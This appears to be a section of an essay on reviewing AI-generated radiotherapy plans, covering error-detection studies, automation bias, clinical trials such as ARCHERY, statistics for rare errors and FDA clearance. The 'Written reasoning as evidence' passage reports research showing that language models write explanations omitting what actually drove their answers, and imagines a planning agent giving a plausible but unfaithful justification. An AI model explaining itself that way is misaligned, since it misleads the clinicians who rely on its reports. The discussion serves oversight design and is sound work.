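In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) produced plans with this fault. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. After a user enters the prescription, targets and margins, the software draws the contours and makes the plan. It follows a fixed sequence, so it is not an agent. The planning directive specified a margin around the prostate of 4 millimetres at the back and 6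 elsewhere, but for four patients the researchers entered 3 millimetres in every direction.

The software met the target goals on the planning target volume (PTV) it had built from the wrong margin. On the correct PTV, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target was 56.2 Gy instead of 59.0 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. For the pelvic nodes, it was 41.8 Gy, below the required 44.65 Gy. Measuring these plans on a detector would not have exposed the mistake, because the machine would have delivered the dose that the treatment planning system calculated.

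Incident reports also suggest that this measurement finds few of the errors staff report. *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (Ford et al., 2012) found that measuring IMRT plans before treatment added little to the other checks. The measurement is still worth doing for an agent's plans, since an agent might choose unusual settings that the machine delivers poorly.

### How many errors reviewers catch

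Ford and colleagues examined 292 potentially serious incidents from two US clinics and judged which of 15 common checks could have found each one. None of the incidents had harmed a patient. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) instead reports how many near misses the physics review had actually stopped.

Other teams planted errors for reviewers to find. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) gave eight physicists mock charts containing 17 different errors. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted faulty plans into real weekly chart rounds. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) planted errors in plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant.

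| Study | Check | What the figure means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues (2012) | Physics plan review | Serious incidents the check could have found | 63% |
| Gopan and colleagues (2016) | Physics plan review | Detectable near misses it did find | 38% (47 of 125) |
| Gopan and colleagues (2018) | Physics plan review | Planted errors found | 67% |
| Talcott and colleagues (2020) | Peer review | Planted plans with clinically significant problems found | 55% |
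| Nealon and colleagues (2022) | Physics review of automatic plans, no checklist | Planted errors found | Physicists 68%, trainees 53% |

The 63% is the most errors a perfectly attentive physicist could have found, and no other single check reached 50%. Ford and colleagues also calculated that seven checks together could have found 97% of the incidents. Nealon and colleagues cite the 97% as the share of errors that staff did detect, which makes the system look much safer than the data show.

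The 38% figure comes closest to routine practice, but the near-miss database behind it is incomplete. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which would make the true rate lower, and errors that a physicist fixed during the review without filing a report, which would make it higher.

Planted errors avoid that problem because the researchers know how many there are. But half of the plans in Nealon and colleagues' test contained one. Johnson, Schubert and colleagues point out in *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review* that in ordinary work, a physicist may check several plans before finding a significant problem. People who rarely find anything tend to look less carefully, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in a clinic than in these tests.

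Adding checks helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If two checks each catch 55% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.45², or 80%. But if half the errors are easy, with a 95% chance of detection at each check, and half are hard, with a 15% chance, each check still catches 55% on average, while the two together catch only 64% because both miss most of the hard ones.

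Some errors do seem much easier to catch than others. In Gopan and colleagues' mock charts, physicists caught 92% of the planned doses that differed from the prescription. They never noticed that a plan used the wrong CT scan, although the confidence interval of 0% to 39% suggests they had only about six chances to do so. A mismatch between two numbers is easy to see when both are on the screen, but finding the wrong scan requires someone to wonder whether a newer one exists.

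### Margins, missing slices and checklists

The margin errors that Court and colleagues planted were hard in this sense. Five physicists reviewed 20 plans without seeing the form where the user had entered the margins. Two never commented on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct plans.

That many false alarms would make the check almost useless. If one plan in 100 has a wrong margin, the most selective of the three would flag that plan and about 37 correct ones, and staff would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. The physicists measured a three-dimensional margin by hand or rebuilt it in another program, and two programs can draw slightly different margins from the same numbers.

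Court and colleagues tried two ways to help reviewers. For half the patients, they put the words "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the target's name, but reviewers paid little attention to the names. They later added a reference outline 5 millimetres around the clinical target, but this didn't reduce the false alarms.

Wrong prescriptions were easier to find, and none of the five physicists flagged a correct one. The paper reports a detection rate of 80%, but four physicists found the error in the first round and three in the second, which gives 70% if each round had one wrong prescription, as the paper's list of cases indicates. All five worked at the same institution, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap in detection between prescriptions and margins.

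A planted error can also show that nobody regards a check as their job. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which the team deleted ten slices from a cervical cancer target and asked physicists to approve the contours. No physicist in the final round noticed. Several said that contouring was not part of their clinical work and that they didn't feel comfortable questioning a physician's judgement. They had also treated the approval as a step needed to move the case forward.

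In the same tests, two of four trainee oncologists missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes on a crowded order form. After the team rearranged the form to separate the left and right sides, all five new trainees found the error. But good displays can't prevent every lapse. One radiation therapist said aloud what was wrong with each faulty scan, became distracted, and approved them all.

Before these tests, the team had ranked the risks with failure mode and effects analysis, in which staff score each possible error from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A faulty automatic target contour scored 5 × 9 × 6 = 270, the highest of the seven errors they chose, while a wrong prescription scored 162. The detection score is a guess until someone tests it, and the team had given the missing slices a 5 for difficulty of detection.

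Checklists improve detection, but it is uncertain by how much. In Nealon and colleagues' 2022 study, physicists found 88% of planted errors with a 90-item checklist and 68% without it. They had already reviewed ten similar plans without the list, so practice may explain some of the gain. The team then cut the list to 18 items and randomly assigned trainees to review plans with or without it. Those with the list found 70% of the errors and those without it found 53%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only one in six trainees with the list, and none without it, noticed that the target did not match the intended prescription.

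### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The tests above used automatic plans but had no matching set of human-made ones, so they can't separate automation bias from ordinary lapses in checking. Two experiments on contours come closer to separating them.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, asked 13 physicians to correct bladder cancer targets that software had carried over from an earlier scan in the same session. Every physician corrected the same cases several times over three months, each time starting from a different algorithm's version without knowing which algorithm had produced it. The researchers then measured 13 patches of the target's surface where two algorithms had differed by more than 5 millimetres, using nearby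 landmarks to establish the true position.

After the physicians made their corrections, the contour from the worse algorithm was still less accurate in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). If they had corrected the contours fully, that would have happened only about half the time, because the starting version would not have mattered. They made the larger correction to the worse contour in 119 of the comparisons, so they had noticed some of the difference, but they usually corrected too little. They had an average of ten minutes per case, about as long as teams spend on contours in online replanning.

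The 89% is strong evidence that a review leaves part of a large error uncorrected. It doesn't describe a typical contour, because the researchers deliberately chose patches where the algorithms disagreed.

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, compared editing software-generated contours with drawing them from scratch. Two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate by hand and, two months later, edited contours from commercial software. The table gives Dice scores against a consensus contour drawn by three experts.

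| Prostate contour | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Software, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Software, edited by the oncologist | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Editing improved the software's target contours, but both oncologists drew more accurate ones by hand. Their agreement with each other was nonetheless higher when they edited, at 0.89 compared with 0.78 by hand. A hospital that monitored only agreement between its doctors would have wrongly concluded that editing made their targets more accurate. For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, editing was generally at least as accurate as drawing by hand.

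Another explanation, from Arjmandi and colleagues, is that the oncologists knowingly accepted contours they considered good enough. That would be reasonable if the remaining errors hardly changed the dose. When the team made new plans from each set of contours, target coverage did not differ significantly. But the team appears to have scored each plan on the contours used to make it, and Court and colleagues' plans also scored well that way. A better test would be to plan from the edited contour and calculate the dose that plan gives the consensus target.

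The clearest evidence that wrong AI suggestions can mislead reviewers comes from radiology, though the numbers may not carry over to radiotherapy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. A radiotherapy review takes longer and has more separate steps, which gives the reviewer more chances to notice a problem but also more items to take on trust.

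### Written reasoning as evidence

A planning agent can explain every choice it makes, but a reviewer can find its mistakes by reading those explanations only if they reflect what produced the choices.

Experiments outside medicine show that a model's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, inserted hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may behave differently.

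Something similar could happen in planning. Suppose an agent retrieves notes on five earlier patients who all had 60 Gy in 20 fractions. It might propose the same schedule because it was repeated, but justify it by citing the new patient's stage and age. An oncologist would find nothing wrong with that justification, and it might even be correct, but they couldn't tell from it that the agent would have proposed 60 Gy for almost anyone.

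Ding and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better on a radiotherapy physics exam when asked to explain its reasoning. That is a reason to let an agent reason in text, but it doesn't show that the text reliably records how the agent reached its answer.

Explanations may also fail to protect the reader from an AI's errors. In a study of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians AI predictions based partly on chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw image explanations that could have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. This evidence again comes from diagnosis, and the explanations were highlighted images, so it doesn't settle how an oncologist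 would respond to fluent written reasons, which might well be more persuasive.

Written reasoning is most useful when it contains something the reviewer can check elsewhere. In the example of the woman with a painful vertebra, the agent wrote "no previous radiotherapy". A longer summary might add that her age and diagnosis make earlier treatment unlikely, but that would only make the false statement more convincing. If the agent instead wrote "treatment database searched, no entries; scanned letters not searched", the oncologist would know to check the letters.

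The surrounding program can generate that line from its log of tool calls, without relying on the model's account. The log shows which records the agent opened and which commands it sent, but not why it made a choice. Ding and colleagues describe a similar division of work in a system that evaluated 614 plans. Separate modules calculated the scores and checked the dose limits, and the language model wrote the summary. In end-to-end tests, the summaries always agreed with the modules' results.

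### Designs for sign-off

The simplest design keeps the existing approvals and stops the agent at each of them. An oncologist approves the prescription and contours before optimisation starts, and approves the plan afterwards. This can catch an early error before the agent builds on it, but an agent that could finish overnight may have to wait until someone reviews the contours in the morning. Each approval also needs a person who knows what they are responsible for checking, as the missing slices showed.

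A department can work out in advance which errors its checks don't cover. In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022), ten physicists took 46 high-risk errors from TG-275, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's report *Strategies for effective physics plan and chart review*, and identified which of their own steps checked for each. They followed up the errors that no step covered. Nealon and colleagues note that TG-275 predates the current spread of automation, so a department using an agent would need to add to the list errors such as an incomplete search of the record.

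In another design, a person confirms each change, as in the proton planning system described earlier. UT Southwestern's agents made about 48 changes per plan. At 30 seconds each, confirming them would take about 24 minutes, nearly as long as a full plan review. Confirmation makes more sense for a few consequential actions, such as deleting an objective or changing a dose limit.

Deciding independently, before seeing the agent's proposal, protects oncologists better against automation bias. The oncologist would write down the dose, the number of fractions and the regions to treat, and software would then show any differences from the proposal. This takes little extra time because the oncologist has to make those decisions anyway. Drawing a complete second contour by hand would lose much of the time that automatic contouring saves. Arjmandi and colleagues' results suggest contouring by hand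 where it helps most, at target edges that are hard to see on the scan, and leaving the bladder to the software.

Fixed rules outside the language model are well suited to catching errors that people find tedious or difficult to spot. Court and colleagues suggest that margins measured by different programs should match to within about 1 millimetre. A program with that tolerance could easily distinguish a 3-millimetre margin from a 6-millimetre one, which the physicists could not do reliably by hand. At the back of the prostate, where the correct margin was 4 millimetres, the difference would be at the limit of what the program could detect.

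Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that software checks could find 29% of the near misses at their own institution and 64% of those in an international database. One such tool, described in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, found errors in roughly 25% of charts before the physicist's review, and in about 55% after the developers added a check on imaging orders. The tool also found errors that remained after a manual review. A contributor to the debate *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic* says that automatic checks also make it easier to collect every result, so a department can see which mistakes keep recurring.

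A rule can only catch a problem that somebody anticipated. For example, it could block a spinal cord dose above the cumulative limit, but only if the dose from earlier treatment is in the system. A second language model, such as UT Southwestern's critic agent, can check for less predictable problems, but its judgement is harder to rely on. Ding and colleagues describe tests in which several models from 2024 did notably worse on exam questions when researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above". This matters because a plan reviewer often has to recognise that no available option is acceptable.

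Preventing a wrong entry is also safer than searching for it later. The physicists in Court and colleagues' study ranked default margins for each institution as probably the most effective remedy, followed by an alert when a user changes a default, and they ranked warnings in the user guide last. Nealon and colleagues' surveys support the low ranking of warnings, since only 29% of the trainees said they had gone through all the training material.

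### The case for lighter review of routine plans

In Nealon and colleagues' surveys, 83% of participants said a physics review took less than 30 minutes per plan. If an agent lets a hospital produce more plans, these reviews could become the bottleneck. One response is escalation, in which software sends unusual cases for a full review and the rest get a shorter one.

Suppose a department reviews 1,000 plans a year and 10 contain a serious error. A full review takes 30 minutes and catches 67% of errors, the detection rate Gopan and colleagues measured using mock charts. A short review takes 10 minutes and is assumed to catch 40%. Software flags 200 plans as unusual.

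| Review policy | Staff hours | Errors caught if 7 of the 10 are in flagged plans | Errors caught if only 2 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every plan | 500 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Full review of flagged plans, short review of the rest | 233 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Two full reviews of flagged plans, short review of the rest | 333 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

If the flags are good, the department can use some of the saved time to review the unusual plans twice, and it then catches more errors than before with a third fewer hours. This assumes that the two reviewers work independently, which is optimistic for hard errors. If the 200 flagged plans contain only 2 errors, the flags do no better than chance, and both lighter policies are worse than reviewing everything.

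The choice of flags therefore matters more than the length of the short review. An agent's own confidence would be a poor trigger, because the agent in the vertebra example had no reason to doubt its summary. Flagging gaps, such as an unopened letter from another hospital or an organ without a dose limit, would work better. Earlier radiotherapy, implants and changes to a default margin should also trigger a full review.

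Reviewers could also save time within a plan. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction* uses predicted dose to review automatic brain contours. A 3-millimetre error matters far more where the dose falls steeply, so a reviewer could spend more time on contours there and less on organs far from the beams. But the prediction depends on the target contour, so the oncologist would have to check that contour properly first.

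The 40% for the short review is an assumption, and each department would need to measure its own figure. Talcott and colleagues recommend shortening chart rounds and routinely inserting faulty plans. A department could also insert faulty plans into its short reviews, and return to full reviews if staff began to miss more of them.

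## What clinical validation has shown so far

The amount of checking an agent's plans need depends on how often they are wrong in routine use. Software that does well on its developers' test cases may do worse on a hospital's patients, so researchers usually test it in stages, each closer to use in actual treatment.

### The stages of evidence

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
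|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | The software plans for patients who have already had treatment | Whether its plans meet the dose limits | Whether physicians would use them |
| Blinded review | Clinicians judge plans without knowing who or what made them | Whether experts find the plans acceptable | How they would choose for a patient of their own |
| Silent running | The software plans for current patients, but staff treat them with the usual plan | How it copes with new cases as they arrive | What staff would do with its plans |
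| Supervised use | Staff check and correct the software's plan, then treat the patient with it | Corrections, workload and real choices | Whether patients fare better or worse than with usual planning |
| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which patients get software-assisted planning | Differences that the software causes | Rare harms, and late ones if the trial is short |
| Follow-up | Researchers record tumour control and side effects for years | Whether the treatment worked | The cause of the result, if there is no comparison group |

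Studies can combine stages, and a large randomised trial with long follow-up gives the strongest evidence. Regulators have their own evidence requirements.

Researchers ran the planning agents described earlier on past cases, which puts those agents in the top row of the table. A hospital may have tried one on current patients without publishing the results.

A tool that gives the language model a smaller role has reached a similar stage of validation. *Human-like AI-based Auto-Field-in-Field Whole-Brain Radiotherapy Treatment Planning With Conversation Large Language Model* (2026) describes software that plans whole-brain radiotherapy, one of the simplest treatments to plan. A network trained on 55 cases chooses the settings for a planning function in a commercial treatment planning system, and a language model helps the user adjust the result. Fourteen of 15 test plans were clinically acceptable,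 and planning took about 7 minutes instead of 15. With so few test plans, the true share of unacceptable plans could be from under 1% to 32%.

### Blinded review and the lung study

Reviewers who know that software made a plan may judge it more harshly or more kindly than a colleague's. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026), which presents a dose-prediction network rather than an agent, shows one way to prevent this. The team randomly selected 30 past patients and showed reviewers one plan for each, 15 automatic and 15 human-made. Three oncologists and a physicist, from three countries, each rated 20 of the plans as acceptable, acceptable after minor editing, or unacceptable.

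No reviewer saw both plans for the same patient, so they couldn't guess the source by comparing them. But one group of 15 patients may have been harder to plan for than the other. The team also compared the doses of both plans for all 30 patients, which avoids that problem but involves no clinical judgement.

The Asharq Al-Awsat newspaper article *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتخطيط علاج السرطان... من ساعات إلى دقائق* describes a test of automatic planning for lung cancer, published in *Practical Radiation Oncology* in September 2026. The system uses images that show which parts of the lung work best and steers dose away from them. Three physicians who didn't know the source of the plans judged 87.9% of the automatic ones acceptable without change. Automatic planning took about 8 minutes, compared with two to three hours by hand.

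The study had 33 patients, so 87.9% corresponds to 29 of 33 plans. The 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 97%, which means a hospital might have to correct anywhere from one plan in 30 to more than one in four.

The mean dose to high-functioning lung was 15.1% lower than with conventional manual planning. Automation may not explain the whole reduction. If the human planners worked without the lung-function images, access to those images might have let them achieve a similar dose. The study also predicted fewer cases of radiation pneumonitis (lung inflammation), based on the dose rather than on outcomes in patients.

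### ARCHERY

The best evidence from current patients comes from ARCHERY, a study of the Radiation Planning Assistant. This is the software into which Court and colleagues deliberately introduced wrong margins. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Ajay Aggarwal* (2026), ARCHERY's chief investigator, Ajay Aggarwal, calls it the largest prospective AI trial in radiotherapy.

The Assistant uses trained networks to draw the organs and the areas where the cancer may have spread. A knowledge-based planning function in a commercial treatment planning system then makes the plan, so the Assistant is not an agent.

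*ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023) is a study protocol published three weeks before the first patient joined. The study covered cervical, prostate, and head and neck cancer at six public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa. A clinician outlined the visible tumour on each planning scan, except in prostate cases, where the software outlined the prostate. Local staff made a plan in the usual way and treated the patient with it. The software made a second plan from the same scan, and the local hospitals did not learn how the software's plan scored.

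The main outcome was whether the automatic plan was acceptable, meaning it scored 3 or 4 for both contours and dose. Two experienced oncologists scored the contours from 1 to 4, where a 3 allowed minor edits, and a third settled any disagreement about acceptability. A program compared the doses with preset limits. If the plan broke a limit, two reviewers considered whether something such as a very large tumour excused it.

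The study recruited more than 1,000 patients, and the investigators presented results at a European congress in May 2026. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports that the software planned treatment "to a high standard" in more than 95% of cervical cases and 85% of prostate cases. King's, Aggarwal's university, describes these results as pre-publication and does not define "a high standard", but the phrase presumably refers to the main outcome. King's said in June that the head and neck results would follow later in the year. Head and neck cases will be a harder test because these tumours often lie close to many organs at risk.

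The cervical result is strong because it comes from patients enrolled prospectively in several countries and matches the 95% that the investigators had hoped for.

The prostate result fell short of the standard Aggarwal and colleagues had set. In their protocol, they planned for 330 patients with each cancer so that, if the true rate was 95%, the lower confidence limit would very probably stay above 90%. They considered this necessary because clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate of, for example, 80%. With 330 patients, a result of 85% has a confidence interval of roughly 81% to 89%, entirely below 90%.

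King's nevertheless describes 85% as suitable for routine use. That is defensible if an oncologist reviews every plan and catches the bad ones, because the bad plans would then waste time but cause no harm. It is still a more lenient standard than the protocol's.

The investigators did not compare the automatic plans directly with the manual ones, so nobody knows how many of the hospitals' own plans would have passed. Experts often disagree about whether a plan is acceptable, and some of the 15% may have failed for reasons that would also have led experts to reject a human planner's work.

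ARCHERY measured plan quality, not patients' health. The patients received the manual plan, so tracking their health would not have tested the software. Aggarwal and colleagues also argue that a plan meeting validated criteria should not lead to important differences in tumour control or side effects. This is plausible for large errors in coverage, but it assumes that the criteria include everything that matters to the patient.

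The study also began after the decisions a prescribing agent would have to make, because every patient had already agreed to curative radiotherapy. The study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), excludes people who needed radiotherapy after surgery and those receiving palliative doses, so the woman with a painful vertebra and an old letter in her file could not have taken part. In July 2025, well into recruitment, the entry added an exclusion for metal implants in the treatment field, such as artificial hips.

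### When the plan is for a real patient

Silent running can't show which plan a physician would choose, but McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) tested this at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. Their machine-learning program, which came years before anyone proposed language-model planners, planned curative radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Physicians compared each plan with a human-made one for the same patient, without knowing which was which. They did this for 50 past patients and then for 50 current ones, who received the plan the physician chose.

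| | Past patients | Current patients |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Machine-made plan chosen | 83% | 61% |

Temerty Faculty of Medicine (2021) reports that, across both groups, physicians found 89% of the machine-made plans acceptable and preferred 72% of them, and that planning time fell from 118 to 47 hours. The preference rate was 83% in one group and 61% in the other, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.02). According to Hospital Healthcare Europe, the investigators could not fully explain it.

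The hospital network UHN's announcement, *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, presents the drop as a matter of trust. But the physicians didn't know which plan came from the machine, so distrust could have affected them only if they recognised its style. They may have looked more closely at details outside the standard criteria once they were responsible for the result. The human planners may also have worked more carefully on plans that somebody might use.

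The machine-made plan was still preferred most of the time, but a test on past patients would have overstated its advantage. Comparing an agent's plans with reference plans on a list of dose limits could overstate the agent's advantage too.

Other teams have used automatic planning under supervision, without a language model. In *First implementation of full-workflow automation in radiotherapy* (2022), rectal cancer patients went from the start of simulation to the end of their first treatment in an average of 23.2 minutes. Staff corrected the automatic target contours by hand and approved the resulting plans without optimising them again. *Clinical commissioning and introduction of an in‐house artificial intelligence (AI) platform* (2024) describes how Li, Sheng and colleagues at Duke University prepared a head and neck IMRT planner for clinical use.

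The Catharina Ziekenhuis, a Dutch hospital, uses AI to prepare breast cancer plans, and a radiation oncologist checks every one. ICT&health's *AI helpt Catharina Ziekenhuis bij snellere voorbereiding radiotherapie* reports that one of the hospital's researchers estimates this could cut planning from 85 minutes to between 20 and 25. About 70% to 86% of the plans need no changes, but the check is still necessary because the rest do.

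### From better doses to better outcomes

A lower organ dose doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. In the ARTIX trial, weekly replanning made no significant difference to saliva flow, a result that only a randomised comparison could show.

Sparing the best-functioning parts of the lung has had more clinical validation than the software that automates it. *A phase 2 randomized clinical trial* assigned 122 patients with lung cancer to standard planning or to plans that avoided high-functioning lung. The avoidance plans lowered the dose to those areas, but the main outcome was the change in lung ventilation three months after treatment. The team also recorded lung damage and breathing tests, with a median follow-up of about 30 months.

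*Study protocol for the TROG 21.08 VITaL trial* describes a randomised trial that uses lung-function imaging to improve patients' quality of life. The protocol reports that moderate or worse pneumonitis affects 23% to 44% of patients with stage 3 disease who have immunotherapy after radiation, and that 10% to 15% have to stop the immunotherapy because of it. A planning method that prevented some of these cases could therefore affect survival as well as comfort.

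Trials that measure outcomes such as pneumonitis and tumour control need many patients. A trial needs about 290 patients in each group to detect a fall in pneumonitis from 30% to 20% with 80% power. If usual planning controls 80% of tumours, a trial needs about 1,000 patients in each group to show that the control rate with an agent's plans is at most 5 percentage points lower. Plan quality is an attractive substitute because a team can measure it in weeks on a few dozen scans.

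*Beyond Standard Radiotherapy* states that few randomised trials of AI planning exist, at least for head and neck cancer. It describes one, registered as NCT05979883, that compares machine-learning-assisted planning with standard planning on early side effects and patients' own reports of their health.

Follow-up results exist for a narrower use of AI. In the INRT-AIR study, which *Recent trends of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* summarises, an algorithm identified suspicious lymph nodes in head and neck patients, and oncologists did not give precautionary radiation to node regions that looked normal. After two years, no patient had a recurrence confined to one of those untreated regions. This supports treating fewer nodes, but it doesn't separate the algorithm's contribution from that of the oncologists.

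### Why small studies miss rare errors

Average plan quality and the rate of dangerous errors need very different numbers of patients. If an agent makes a serious error in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

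| Cases without an error | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of seeing an error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 1.5% |
| 33 | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 330 | 0.9% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 95% |

The UT Southwestern study included 60 cases. Even if none of them had a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 20 patients. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, or about 4,700 if one occurs.

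Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if reviewers notice every error. If reviewers find only 67% of errors, as they did in Gopan and colleagues' mock charts, the requirement rises from 3,000 cases with no detected error to about 4,500. A department that plans 1,000 treatments a year would need more than four years to collect them. The cases are also not fully independent. An agent that reads one hospital's letters correctly 3,000 times may still fail every time on another hospital's format.

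Choosing difficult cases is much more efficient. Suppose one patient in 200 has an earlier course of radiotherapy that appears only in a scanned letter. An ordinary sample of 330 patients would probably include one or two of them, with a 19% chance of including none. If researchers instead collect 300 such patients and the agent finds the earlier course in all of them, they can rule out a miss rate above 1% in this group. That limit corresponds to at most one missed course per 20,000 patients overall, which would take about 60,000 ordinary cases to show.

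Researchers can only collect the kinds of difficult cases they have thought of, so a trial also needs a large sample of ordinary patients to reveal problems that nobody expected.

### A sound trial of an agent

A trial could begin by running the agent silently alongside normal care, as ARCHERY did with its software. The agent should start from the raw record, with its scanned letters, contradictory entries and missing results, and finish with a plan that the treatment machine can deliver. Current studies test parts of this process separately. If five steps each go right in 98% of cases, and their errors are independent, all five go right in only about 90% of cases.

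Besides consecutive patients, the trial needs some chosen because they are unusual, such as people with earlier radiotherapy, a pacemaker, a metal hip, or an organ for which nobody wrote a dose limit. It should also include patients who shouldn't have radiotherapy at all, to test whether the agent proposes a prescription for them anyway. The investigators should report results for the unusual patients separately, since a good average over 1,000 routine cases could hide total failure on 20 difficult ones.

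Evaluations of an agent should count every correction a reviewer makes. If an oncologist redraws a target and the agent then produces an excellent plan, the plan's score partly reflects the oncologist's work. In the rectal cancer study, automatic and corrected targets overlapped well, with an average Dice score of 0.89. But the 95th-percentile distance between their boundaries averaged 18.2 millimetres, so some parts of the outlines were far apart. Researchers should save each contour, prescription and plan before anyone edits it, then record how long the correction took and how much it changed the dose to the corrected target and the organs.

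The hospitals should differ in their scanners, planning systems and record formats. Six centres, as in ARCHERY, are enough to reveal a large difference between sites but give only a rough idea of how well the agent would perform at a seventh. Holding back one or two hospitals until the team has finished adjusting the agent would give a fairer test than adding more patients at the hospital that built it.

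A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the agent needs to plan each case several times. If it makes a dangerous choice for a particular patient in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 35% chance. Repeated runs can't replace new patients, however. For n patients with m runs each, the effective number of independent cases is about

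$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With 300 patients, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 545 separate patients.

The model version, written instructions, tools and stored notes should stay fixed until the trial ends. This is difficult in a long trial. ARCHERY recruited for almost two years, and companies release several new language models in that time and may withdraw old ones. A hospital could keep the same version by running an open model on its own computers, or by getting the supplier to guarantee access. If the team has to change versions during the trial, it should analyse the periods before and after the change separately.

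When silent running gives good results, the trial can move to supervised treatment and randomise patients between agent-assisted and usual planning. The same reviewers should check both groups' plans to the same standard. Independent experts can then score the approved plans without knowing how each was made, while the hospitals follow the patients for tumour control and side effects. A trial that stops at the last fraction would miss spinal cord damage, which usually takes at least six months to appear.

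### Monitoring after an update

A trial result applies to the version investigators tested. After an update to the model, its instructions or the treatment planning system (TPS), the hospital can rerun its fixed set of past cases and compare doses as well as pass rates. It can then run the new version silently on current patients for a while, with the old version still in use.

Once staff start using the new version, a rise in the correction rate gives an early warning. If reviewers normally correct 15% of an agent's plans and an update raises this to 25%, they would correct about 25 of the next 100 plans instead of the expected 15, a difference of 2.8 standard deviations. At 1,000 plans a year, the hospital would have that evidence in about five weeks.

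Serious errors are too rare for a single hospital to monitor this way. If an update triples their rate from 1 to 3 in 1,000, the hospital would expect three in the following year instead of one. But even at the old rate, three or more would occur in about 8% of years. Hospitals that use the same version would have to pool their incident reports to detect such an increase within months.

A falling correction rate may mean that the agent's plans have improved or that reviewers have become less careful. Planting known errors among the plans helps distinguish the two. If reviewers still find as many of the planted errors as before, the plans have probably improved.

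## What the law requires and who is responsible

Even if an agent does well in trials, a regulator decides whether a company may sell the software, and a qualified professional has to authorise each patient's irradiation before a hospital uses the agent's plan to treat them. If the treatment injures someone, a court may have to decide who pays. Separate laws govern these decisions, so a court could find that a hospital used a cleared product negligently, or that a defective product misled a careful physician.

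### Clearance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and sorts them into three classes by risk. Treatment planning systems and AI contouring tools are in class II, the middle one. To sell such a product, a company usually files a 510(k) notification, which must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The company often doesn't need to run a trial in patients.

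The Radiation Planning Assistant, the software in the ARCHERY study, went through this process. FDA (2023) accepted Varian's planning system Eclipse as the predicate, even though the Assistant draws contours with deep learning and that version of Eclipse did not. The justification in the application was that users of both products review and edit the output before treatment. The application included software and performance tests but no clinical tests.

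The clearance covers head and neck, cervical and breast cancer and brain metastases, but not prostate cancer, which ARCHERY also studied. Staff must import every contour and plan into their own TPS, review and edit it there, and recalculate the dose. The maker of an agent that sent plans straight to the treatment machine would struggle to claim equivalence on the same grounds. For simpler treatments, though, FDA accepted a workflow in which the Assistant makes the plan before anyone has checked the contours. A user who then changes a contour has to delete the plan.

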